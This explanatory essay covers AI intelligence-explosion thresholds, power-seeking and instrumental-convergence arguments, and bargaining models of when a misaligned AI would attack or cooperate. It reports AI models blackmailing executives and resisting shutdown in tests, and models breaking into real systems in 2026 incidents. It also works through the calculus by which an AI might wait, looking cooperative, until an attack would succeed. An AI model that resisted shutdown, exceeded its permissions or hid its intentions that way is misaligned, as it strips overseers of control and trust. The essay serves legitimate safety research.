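Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and favored their own answers to the same questions. Still, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also reports low originality when agents chose their own topics. Two AI reviewers rated the five resulting papers well for correctness but much lower for novelty, and mostly judged them good enough for a workshop but not a main conference.

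### Why the results point in different directions

Better models explain only part of the difference between these tests. Opus 5.5 is newer than any model Kirgis and colleagues used, but Opus 4.8, whose papers the graders rejected, used compute 84% as efficiently as the best experts in TasteVal. A model can therefore be close to expert level at choosing experiments for a fixed problem and still fail at open-ended research.

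How well a model does research depends heavily on the kind of feedback it gets. In TasteVal, the model can try something, see the score and try again, whereas in open-ended research it has to decide what to measure, whether the evidence is good enough, and when to abandon an idea. Even a clear score is not enough when the task needs a new idea, as Epoch AI's test shows.

Inside a company, human researchers can supply the ideas and judgement that agents lack. They pick the problem, pass the well-defined parts to agents and throw away bad results. This fits METR's findings, as reported by Globaia, that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic can therefore make much faster progress even with AI that would write a poor research paper by itself.

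The speedup from this way of working may be limited because people still have to read, judge and redirect everything the agents produce. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace does not show that the acceleration will compound, but Cunningham and colleagues give a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration that researchers could use to check whether it will.

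Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. From past models, they estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7 (a natural-logarithm unit), or about 4.5 points when it doubles. The condition becomes:

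1 × gain per point × 6.5 > 1, so the gain per point must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%

Doubling efficiency makes AI about 4.5 points better, and that improvement has to roughly double research effort for progress to keep accelerating. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point better than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If productivity grew by the same percentage with each point, that percentage is:

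4<sup>1/16</sup> − 1 ≈ 0.09, or 9% per point

| Speed-up over 16 points | Gain per point |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 4% |
| 4 times | 9% |
| 8 times | 14% |
| 12 times | 17% |

On these assumptions, the speed-up would have to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is the staff's own estimate, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. Even an accurate figure would measure people's productivity, not the output of the whole research process, which also needs compute. If labor counts for 55% of research, as in the model Tadepalli uses, a fourfold gain in labor raises research effort only about 2.1-fold, or 5% per point.

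The calculation also mixes two models, because the survey accompanied Claude Mythos Preview while the 16 points measure progress up to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is even smaller.

However, 9% is an average, and the gain per point is probably rising, since recent models can take over whole tasks where early ones could only suggest a few lines of code. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 20% in total, the last eight would have to raise it 3.3-fold to keep the average at 9%. That is about 16% per point, just above the threshold.

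The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. At the highest estimate, efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. At the lowest estimate, 1.5-fold a year, the threshold would rise to about 42%. The finding that AI progress is not yet sustaining itself is a reasonable best guess, but the highest estimate of algorithmic progress would reverse it.

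Jaffe and Sherburn give another reason to expect stronger feedback. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI gets more research out of each unit of inference compute. TasteVal suggests that better AI also gets more research out of each unit of experimental compute, about 15% more per index point.

A fully automated laboratory might split its research budget equally between running AI researchers and running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one index point is worth as much as 15–30% more inference compute. If the figure is 21%, better AI researchers would contribute half of that, or 10.5% per point, which is below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Better-chosen experiments would add another 7.5%, bringing the total to 18%, so on these numbers the acceleration would sustain itself.

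But no laboratory is fully automated. If a third of the budget still went to human researchers, the feedback would be strong enough only in the upper half of Cunningham and colleagues' range, and it would be too weak across the whole range if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The calculation also assumes that efficiency on TasteVal's small, tidy tasks carries over to experiments on thousands of chips.

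Cunningham and colleagues' calibration is compatible with Tadepalli's simulation, in which 49% of draws produced an explosion. The calibration uses reported productivity to estimate how strongly AI progress has recently contributed to further AI progress, while the simulation projects past trends into the long run. Feedback can be too weak for an explosion in 2026 and strong enough later, so a result below the threshold today does not rule out any of those draws. The simulation uses no data on how much AI currently helps researchers, so the 49% is not the chance that AI has already crossed the threshold.

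## Why might advanced AI seek power whatever its goal?

In *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the influential argument that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals looked harmless. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". If he is right, an intelligence explosion would be more dangerous, because the AI it produced might not do only what its makers intended.

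### Omohundro's argument

An earlier paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), named four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The 2008 list is longer, and Omohundro derived it from two assumptions. An AI chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and it can change its own software and hardware. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk from 2008, he applied them to a robot that wants only to play chess:

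1. A better algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. A botched change could ruin every later game, so it will study its own workings first.
2. To tell whether a change is an improvement, it needs a clear statement of its goals. If it values checkers as well as chess, it also has to know how much of one is worth giving up for the other. A utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, settles this.
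3. If somebody changes its goal from chess to checkers, it will play less chess. That is a loss by the standard of its present goal, so it will protect the goal.
4. If somebody switches it off, it will play no chess at all, so it will resist.
5. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for chess, as for nearly everything else, so it will try to get more of them. Nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts.

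Step 2 relies on the economic idea that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could pay for one journey after another and end up back at the start. In business and in nature, rivals exploit only the inconsistencies they have found. But Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for all of its own inconsistencies and remove them, as long as this did not take too many resources.

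He allowed three exceptions to goal protection. An AI might have the odd goal of having a different goal. It might delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. Or it might add a desire to retaliate against anyone who harmed it, even at its own expense, and let its rivals see the change, which would make its threats credible and might deter an attack. He credited this last case to Shulman.

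By adding "unless explicitly counteracted", Omohundro allowed that designers could prevent these tendencies, but he thought this would be difficult. He expected an intelligent system to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion to editing its own code, it might build a second system to do the work instead. This is a good reason not to forbid one narrow act while leaving the motive for it in place. It is a weaker reason to think that a broader goal would fail, because an AI that cared about staying under human control would have no motive to build the second system.

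In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) restated the argument as "instrumental convergence", the idea that some things are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns without any urge to do so, because it keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with other things they want. Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Together, the two ideas suggest that people could predict some of an AI's behavior while knowing almost nothing about its final goal.

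Bostrom argued that survival matters less to software than to people, because an AI that can copy itself does not need any particular copy to keep running as long as something continues to pursue its goal. He therefore thought protecting the goal was more fundamental than protecting the self. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that an agent has reason to protect even its goal, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue any goal it has. An obvious reply is that the agent decides before the change, when it still has the goal and can foresee the result.

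### Two mathematical versions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of what Omohundro and Bostrom had argued in words about resources. In its model, the universe is divided into regions, and the AI acts separately in each. The AI can gather resources in one region and spend them in another, and it tries to maximise the total value it places on all the regions.

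People live in one of them. Suppose the AI doesn't care what happens there but can gather more resources there than it uses up. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal plan includes taking some. If the AI does care about the human region, it still takes resources from it whenever:

value gained in other regions > the most that any change in the human region could matter to the AI

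In their example, each region is a row of bits. The AI can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Suppose the human region is 1010, another region is 0000, and the AI values only the second. It burns all four human bits and uses the energy to turn 0000 into 1111.

If the AI values 1s in the human region too, people may still not get what they want there. No optimal plan leaves more than one 0 in the region, because the AI could always burn one 0 to turn another into a 1. People who wanted 1010, which has two 0s, would not get it whether or not the AI valued 1s there.

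Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result unsurprising because an AI that cares nothing for people will not treat them well. He compares this to grinding coffee beans with little thought for their welfare. He adds that designers choose how much weight the AI gives to the human region, and that with a large enough weight it would move resources in rather than out. But in the example a large weight is not enough, because the AI would fill the region with 1s. The AI must also value the same things there as the people do, and the two sides disagree about how hard that is to arrange.

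The theorem is a stronger argument against the view that a powerful AI would ignore people because space contains far more energy than Earth. An AI that could collect energy from both would do so, unless collecting Earth's share used more resources than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10<sup>8</sup> joules in living matter.

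The best-known theorem, from *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021), is about options rather than resources. The paper models an AI that moves between states, each with its own reward. A state gives the AI more power if the AI can expect to do better from there, averaged over the goals it might have.

For example, an AI might be able to either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it pick any one of three others. Nobody knows its goal, so each of the four outcomes gets an independent random value from the same range. Each is then equally likely to be the best, so there is a three in four chance that the AI must keep running to reach the best one.

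Shuffling fixed values gives the same answer. Of the 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the outcomes, six give the 4 to shutdown and 18 give it to another outcome. Turner and colleagues use shuffles like these to define what "most" goals favor. Roughly, they prove that if choice A leaves open a relabelled copy of every future that choice B leaves open, at least as many shuffles favor A as favor B. Such models usually treat shutdown as a single state that leads nowhere else, so most goals favor avoiding it.

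The AI has to be able to choose among the extra outcomes. If one were picked at random instead, and the outcomes' values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, continuing to run would be the better bet only half the time.

### Is power useful for most goals?

Getting from these theorems to a disaster takes four separate claims:

1. Power is useful for most goals.
2. Advanced AI will seek it.
3. The AI will get it.
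4. The result will be catastrophic for people.

Bostrom's definition combines the first two claims, because he infers that agents will probably pursue whatever would help them. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the claim that power is useful depends on what it means to "promote" a goal.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the argument precise. He describes an AI's position by the gambles available to it, where a gamble assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He assumes that the AI maximises expected utility and that its goal is random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If a move keeps every gamble the AI already had and adds new ones, the AI is more likely to make the move than to refuse it. If the move expands the set of gambles in every direction, as gaining money or computing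 power might, the AI will almost certainly make it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict which one an AI with a random goal is more likely to make. For example, an AI might have to choose between two positions that give it different control over four possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each.

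| What the AI wants | Chance of success if it can rule one out | Chance of success if it can boost one |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 83% |
| To reach one good outcome | 33% | 50% |

An AI that would be satisfied with most outcomes would rather be able to rule one out, while an AI that would be satisfied with only a few would rather be able to make one of them more likely. We therefore can't tell which of these positions is more powerful without knowing something about the AI's goal.

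In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also considers an AI with random desires and finds less convergence than Bostrom expected. Rational choice makes the AI somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and keep more future choices open. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. For example, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be delayed by stopping to gather resources.

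Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both find that keeping options open is useful. Tarsney infers that survival is useful too by assuming that an AI could always reproduce the effects of its own destruction by doing nothing, so staying alive never closes off an option. He admits that this assumption takes some idealisation, and his conclusion no longer follows if staying alive means giving up other options.

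A more basic problem affects both. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out in *Artificial Intelligence* that human intentions and training shape an AI's goals, so those goals may be nothing like a random draw. Real goals could make power much more or much less attractive than the theorems suggest.

### Would AI seek it?

Something can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting it. Gallow might find a billion dollars helpful but isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time. To see how much this matters in the small case, suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and avoiding shutdown reduces the value the AI gets by 0.3, perhaps because it has to fight or deceive people.

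| Outcomes the AI can pick from if it keeps running | Share of goals that favor running, at no cost | Share at a cost of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 45% |
| 10 | 91% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 70% |

A moderate cost to running makes most goals favor shutdown when there are three outcomes, but most goals still favor running when there are a thousand. Even with unlimited outcomes, the share of goals that favor running would not exceed 70%, because no outcome can be worth 0.3 more than shutdown when shutdown is worth more than 0.7.

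This is close to Tarsney's conclusion. An AI with a good chance of near-absolute power could bring about almost anything it wanted, so most goals would give it reason to try, unless it had to sacrifice a great deal or could already do well without power. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for that much power and trying to get it is dangerous, he thinks the argument is of little use for predicting what an AI will do.

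Thorstad's main objection is that agents usually have several goals at once. He could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument requires an AI to want power so much that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. Thorstad calls this "catastrophic goal pursuit" and finds no proof of it in the theorems. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that an AI would go from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people.

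Those who expect a catastrophe reply that an AI could cause one through indifference, without being hostile. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page by If Anyone Builds It, compares instrumental goals to refuelling, which almost all drivers have to do whatever their destination. But most drivers pay for their fuel, and their need for it is very little evidence of what they would do to get it.

Thorstad also objects to the counting behind the theorem about options. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep forever, the theorem's reasoning implies that most goals would favor entering that network. In the small case, if shutdown were split into five outcomes with independent values, the best outcome would be one of the shutdown outcomes five times in eight. If real AIs reasoned this way, designers could make them safe by adding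 enough of these harmless states. But if real AIs would see that the five outcomes are nearly identical and value them alike, counting states is a poor guide to what they will do.

Defenders can answer that the outcomes open to a running AI differ from one another, because it could change the world in many ways, while every version of counting sheep leaves the world as it was. This supports the idea that running keeps more options open, but not the figure of three in four, which depended on treating all the outcomes as independent.

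The counting also leaves out where goals come from. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If someone shuffled his values at random, he would do something terrible three times in four. But his upbringing shaped his values, so adding more crimes to the list would not make him much more likely to commit one. He expects the same of a superintelligent AI with reasonable training and some capacity for moral learning.

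Tarsney is less sure that anyone can count on this. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and before releasing an AI, developers may find it hard to be confident that training has removed an unwanted tendency. He thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But he is undecided about whether giving AI the right goals will be hard.

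Thorstad's evidence that it may not be so hard is that language models already understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about behavior, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when it has a task to finish.

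### Would it get power, and would that be catastrophic?

The theorems do not show whether an AI would succeed in gaining power. Bales and colleagues describe three ways it might. It could be far better than people at things that bring power, such as making money or developing weapons. A great many copies of it could work together. Or people could hand it power, as a military might by letting AI control its drones. An intelligence explosion would make the first two much more likely. An AI that expected to lose a fight might do better by cooperating, a comparison Shulman made in 2010.

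One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would go along with any request, which gives each of them complete control over the toppings. If they wanted different toppings and stopped deferring, each person's power would limit the others'. An AI whose goals conflicted with people's would similarly have a reason to reduce their power, and might also take resources they need to live.

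Thorstad doubts that every loss of power would be a catastrophe. Drawing on work by Adam Bales, he distinguishes losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation from losing the ability to build a flourishing life. People could lose that influence and still be able to build flourishing lives. Losing it would still be a great loss, and many people would find it hard to accept, but it would be much less severe than extinction.

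All four claims have to hold, so modest doubts about each can greatly reduce the overall probability. Suppose someone accepts that power is useful and assigns a 50% chance to each of the other three claims: that an AI will seek power, that it will succeed if it tries, and that the result will be catastrophic if it succeeds. The overall chance of catastrophe is then one in eight. Bales and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that an AI catastrophe by 2070 is more than 10% likely. Figures like these are far too low to show that disaster is the default outcome, but few people would accept such odds from any other technology.

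### What AI systems have done so far

When an AI system resists its operators or does damage, there are at least three possible explanations:

- It has an instrumental drive, and does these things because they help its goal. It should stop when they no longer help.
- Somebody specified the task badly. The behavior should stop when they state the task properly.
- It is imitating human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to die. The behavior should depend on how closely the situation resembles such a story.

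Some of the clearest early cases involved badly specified tasks. Bales and colleagues describe a system trained on a boat-racing game that rewarded it for points instead of for winning. It steered in circles to collect points and never tried to win the race. Another system learned to collect shields in a world with monsters, then kept collecting them in a world without monsters. This was a habit left over from training, although it looks like hoarding. An agent with an instrumental drive would have stopped, because the shields no longer helped with anything.

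Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies in more threatening situations. In the best-known test, a model managed email at a fictional company and had a goal such as promoting American competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway, which makes Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o less reassuring.

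Part of the pattern fits an instrumental drive. The models almost never misbehaved when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict between their goal and the company's. But some also resorted to blackmail when they learned that their replacement would share their goal. On Bostrom's account, an AI in that position has little reason to resist, because its replacement would pursue the same goal. Either these models placed some value on their own survival, or they were imitating a familiar kind of story.

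The test made imitation likely because it put the secret and the threat close together and left the model few other options. However, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. A model's statements about its beliefs may be unreliable, but the difference makes the behavior harder to dismiss as harmless play-acting.

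In *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models simple problems to solve and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when instructed not to. The highest rate of interference was 97%.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind had already examined an earlier version of this test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions said that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The best explanation for the resistance in that version is a badly specified task, since the models had two conflicting orders and followed the wrong one. This does not fully explain the results of the later study, where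 the rate of resistance also depended on whether the prompt drew attention to the model's own survival. That should not affect an agent that cared only about finishing the problems, so imitation probably played a part. All these models are now well behind the frontier, and current ones may resist at very different rates.

The evidence from 2026 includes real accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks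 recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which exclude a separate incident that UK government testers reported.

A badly specified task explains much of this. Testers had asked the models to attack computer systems and told them, wrongly, that the systems were not real. A model that wanted power for later use would have had a reason to hide its actions. The models also seem unlikely to have been imitating stories about rebellious machines, since nothing threatened them. But their recklessness does resemble that of Omohundro's chess robot, which harms people because its goal gives it no reason not to. Better instructions might have prevented these break-ins, but a model that ignores signs of real damage could do the same elsewhere if nobody has described its situation correctly.

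Four incidents also don't give a rate without the number of tests, and Anthropic was assessing its own models. By Anthropic's account, the models went too far in doing what testers had asked. The argument about resources predicts that an AI would gather money, computing power or access that its task did not call for, and the incidents provide little evidence of that.

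## When would such an AI attack, and when would it cooperate?

An AI that wants resources can earn them by working for people, or try to seize them and risk losing. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that Omohundro's drives are therefore less dangerous in an AI that might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of it. Reducing such an AI's chance of success also gives it less reason to attack.

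### The attack threshold

The AI has to compare the value it places on three outcomes:

- **W** is the value of winning.
- **F** is the value of attacking and failing, after which people would probably delete or retrain it.
- **C** is the value of cooperating.

If its chance of success is p, an attack is worth pW + (1 − p)F on average. The AI does better by attacking when this is more than C, which happens when:

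p > (C − F)/(W − F)

With W at 100 and F at 0, the threshold depends only on what cooperation is worth.

| Value of cooperating (C) | Threshold | AI with a 10% chance of success | AI with a 70% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | attacks | attacks |
| 60 | 60% | cooperates | attacks |
| 99 | 99% | cooperates | cooperates |

An AI might value cooperation at 5 if its developers plan to replace it within months. It would have almost nothing to lose by attacking, so it would attack even with poor odds of winning. An AI that values cooperation at 99 already has nearly everything it wants and would attack only if it were almost certain to win.

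The AI's chance of success affects both whether it attacks and whether an attack succeeds. Suppose C is 60 and better security cuts that chance from 70% to 50%. If the AI attacked regardless, the risk of a takeover would fall to 50%. Under the rule, the risk falls to zero because the AI no longer attacks. If C were 5, the AI would still attack, and the risk would be 50%.

Threats of punishment deter an attack by lowering F, so they work only if the punishment is worse than what the AI already expects. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that fines or criminal penalties would add no deterrence for a misaligned AI that already expects its owners to shut it down. For such an AI, C is about equal to F, so the threshold is close to zero.

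### Cheap goals and credible promises

Shulman suggested two ways to reduce the danger if nobody can build robustly safe AI. Designers could give an AI goals that people can satisfy with few resources, and people could make credible promises to reward it for cooperating.

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might need 99% of the universe before it valued cooperation at 99. An AI that only wants a certain signal to stay on could reach 99 with just some electricity, and its developers could cut the signal if it misbehaved. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies the same idea to wants that appear in training by accident. If an AI turns out to want something that takes few resources to provide, refusing it creates an unnecessary opponent. Under the proposal, developers should stop satisfying the want if they catch the AI behaving dangerously,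 and should not satisfy it at all if doing so would make the AI less useful or much more ambitious.

Even if an AI's goal takes few resources to satisfy, guaranteeing that it stays satisfied can take many. If people might switch off the signal, the AI has a reason to take control of the switch, and perhaps of anyone who could reach it. It also has a reason to hide anything that might look like misbehavior.

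The value of a promise depends on whether the AI believes it. Suppose people offer the AI something it values at 99, and it thinks they will keep their word with probability q and otherwise expects nothing. Cooperation is then worth 99q. The threshold is 99% with complete trust, about 59% with 60% trust, and about 5% with 5% trust, so a change in trust alone can move the AI to any row of the table.

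### Do AI goals have diminishing returns?

Most people value a second million dollars less than the first, which makes them unwilling to gamble the first to get it. If AIs have similar preferences, a modest share of the world's resources could be worth almost as much to them as all of it. In a later conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman argued that all goals lead to this kind of risk aversion, "save for a narrow class of exceptions". Omohundro's resource drive would then give an AI a reason to do what people asked, whatever its goal, if people securely controlled the resources it needed.

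Salamon's talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, on joint work that was mostly Shulman's, gives the example of an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. The AI can have either a trillionth of the universe for certain or a 10% chance of getting all of it.

- If a trillionth of the universe has room for the maximum, the AI takes the certain share.
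- If the maximum would fill the universe, the gamble is worth 100 billion times as much, so the AI gambles.
- If the maximum is far more than the universe can hold, the AI's best hope may be that unknown physics gives access to much more. It then wants resources mainly for physics experiments, and Salamon doubted that a trillion times the resources would make those a trillion times as useful.

The last step is speculative, since the decisive experiment might need an enormous machine. Salamon also noted that most people would reportedly choose a guaranteed happy life over a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting 10<sup>100</sup> years. But evolution and culture shaped that preference, and AI training may produce quite different ones.

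*If Anyone Builds It* takes the opposite view. A superintelligence might care about thousands or millions of strange things, and the whole universe would serve any want without a natural limit better than a share of it would. How much this matters depends on how strong the unlimited wants are, which nobody knows. If an AI gets 99 units of value from its limited wants, and owning the universe would add only 1 from its unlimited ones, the threshold is still 99%. If owning the universe would add 1 for every galaxy, the 99 is negligible beside the billions it could gain, and the AI behaves almost as if it had no limited wants.

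### How much would an AI need?

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by Forethought, recommends training AIs to value extra resources less and less, whatever else they want. In its main example, the value of w dollars to the AI is:

value = 1 − e<sup>−0.01w</sup>

The value rises quickly at first and never reaches 1. To this AI, $394 is worth 0.98, so the entire universe is worth only about 2% more. A risk-neutral AI values twice the resources twice as much. The table shows the smallest payment that would keep each AI from rebelling if its chance of success were 50%.

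| AI's trust that people will pay | Risk-averse AI | Risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $69 | 50% of the universe |
| 90% | $81 | 56% |
| 60% | $179 | 83% |
| 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 50% or less | no payment is enough | no payment is enough |

Spread over time, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $1,000 a day, which may still be much less than its work is worth. But an AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come.

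This wide range makes the proposal more plausible, since developers would not need to hit an exact target. It also makes success hard to check. The less risk-averse AI is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001, so in tests with small sums it would look nearly the same as a risk-neutral AI. The two differ only when the stakes are in the millions or more, and developers can't easily run a realistic test in which an AI could win control of the world.

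### Attack now or wait?

During an intelligence explosion, an AI's chance of success may rise from month to month. That gives it a reason to wait, as long as it expects to be there later with its goals intact. If failure is worth nothing to it, waiting to attack beats attacking now when:

chance of lasting until later × later chance of success > chance of success now

Suppose an attack would succeed 20% of the time today and 80% of the time in a year. An AI with a 50% chance of lasting the year has a 40% chance of eventually winning if it waits, so it does better to wait. If it has only a 10% chance of lasting, because developers will almost certainly retrain it, waiting gives it an 8% chance of winning and it does better to attack today. Waiting is the better choice when its chance of lasting the year is above 25%.

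An AI that is waiting until it can win a conflict looks the same as one that prefers to cooperate. Years of good behavior from a capable AI would therefore be weak evidence about what it would do once it could win, though they would rule out some AIs that had reason to attack early.

Frequently replacing AI models has mixed effects. It pushes a misaligned AI to attack while it is weak, when the attempt will probably fail and people will learn from it. But a government would not want to rely on such attacks failing if they fail only 80% of the time. A promise to preserve old models would reduce the pressure to attack early, though it would also make it safer for an AI to wait for better odds. The promise helps most when the AI gains something from cooperating besides the chance to attack later.

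A misaligned AI that helps build its successor might take less risk by quietly passing on its goals than by attacking. Developers would then need to monitor how AIs do research as well as whether they try to escape.

An offer can also become too small as the AI's chance of success rises. If cooperation is worth 60, the offer is ample when that chance is 20% but inadequate by the time it reaches 80%. People might have years to raise the offer or improve their security in a slow explosion, but only weeks in a fast one.

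Deals therefore make most sense while AI is capable but not dominant, and people should use them to secure lasting benefits. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests paying AIs to admit that they are misaligned, report security holes and help with the research needed to make stronger AIs safe. The deal could even be with an early version of a very powerful AI, partway through training. That AI would have to consider that any chance to escape might be a test.

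### Would people keep their promises?

Salib and Goldstein treat people as a second player with their own reasons to attack, where an attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have a replacement that shares 80%. The company gets the benefit of the switch, but everyone bears the risk of how the AI reacts. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the result with these payoffs:

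| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is known as a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are only illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation might have a different structure.

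A law against arbitrary shutdown would not solve this, in their view, because people would gain by repealing it. A court also could not enforce a contract in which each side agreed not to destroy the other, since nobody would be left to sue. They propose instead letting AIs own property, make ordinary contracts and sue, as corporations can. An AI might trade a cancer cure for computing power. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would lose all future trades if they fought.

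In their example, trade would have to make peace worth more than 5,000 to each side to remove the gain from a surprise attack. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better to attack as well, because it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. If peace were worth 6,000, staying peaceful would be the better choice only for a side that thought the other at least 50% likely to do the same. If peace were worth 10,000, about 17% would be enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law would help here too, by giving both sides a shared expectation of what the other will do.

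One objection is that people may soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply with the principle of comparative advantage, under which even an AI that is better than people at everything can gain by leaving them the work where its lead is smallest. This shows that trading with people is better for the AI than ignoring them, but not that it is better than conquering them. The land and energy that support people could run more AIs instead, and the more productive those AIs are, the more the AI would gain by taking these resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system able to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people. Their argument concerns AIs of "moderate power", a range they expect to be wide.

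Property rights could also help an AI reach that point. *Risk-Averse AIs* compares small wages to the expensive wine that a dictator gives his generals, who already command armies and gain little extra power from the wine. The comparison is reasonable for a wage of 10 cents a day, but much less so for an AI that is free to earn and invest as a corporation does.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein is less optimistic about bargaining. He applies a standard theory of war in which two sides fight, despite the losses, because they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. He expects both problems to be especially likely between people and AIs. People struggle to measure an AI's abilities or interpret its inner workings, and the two sides may analyze the same information differently. If people thought an AI had a 20% chance of winning, they might offer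 it a deal worth 30. But an AI that put its own chance at 70% would refuse, even if people would have been willing to offer more had they known.

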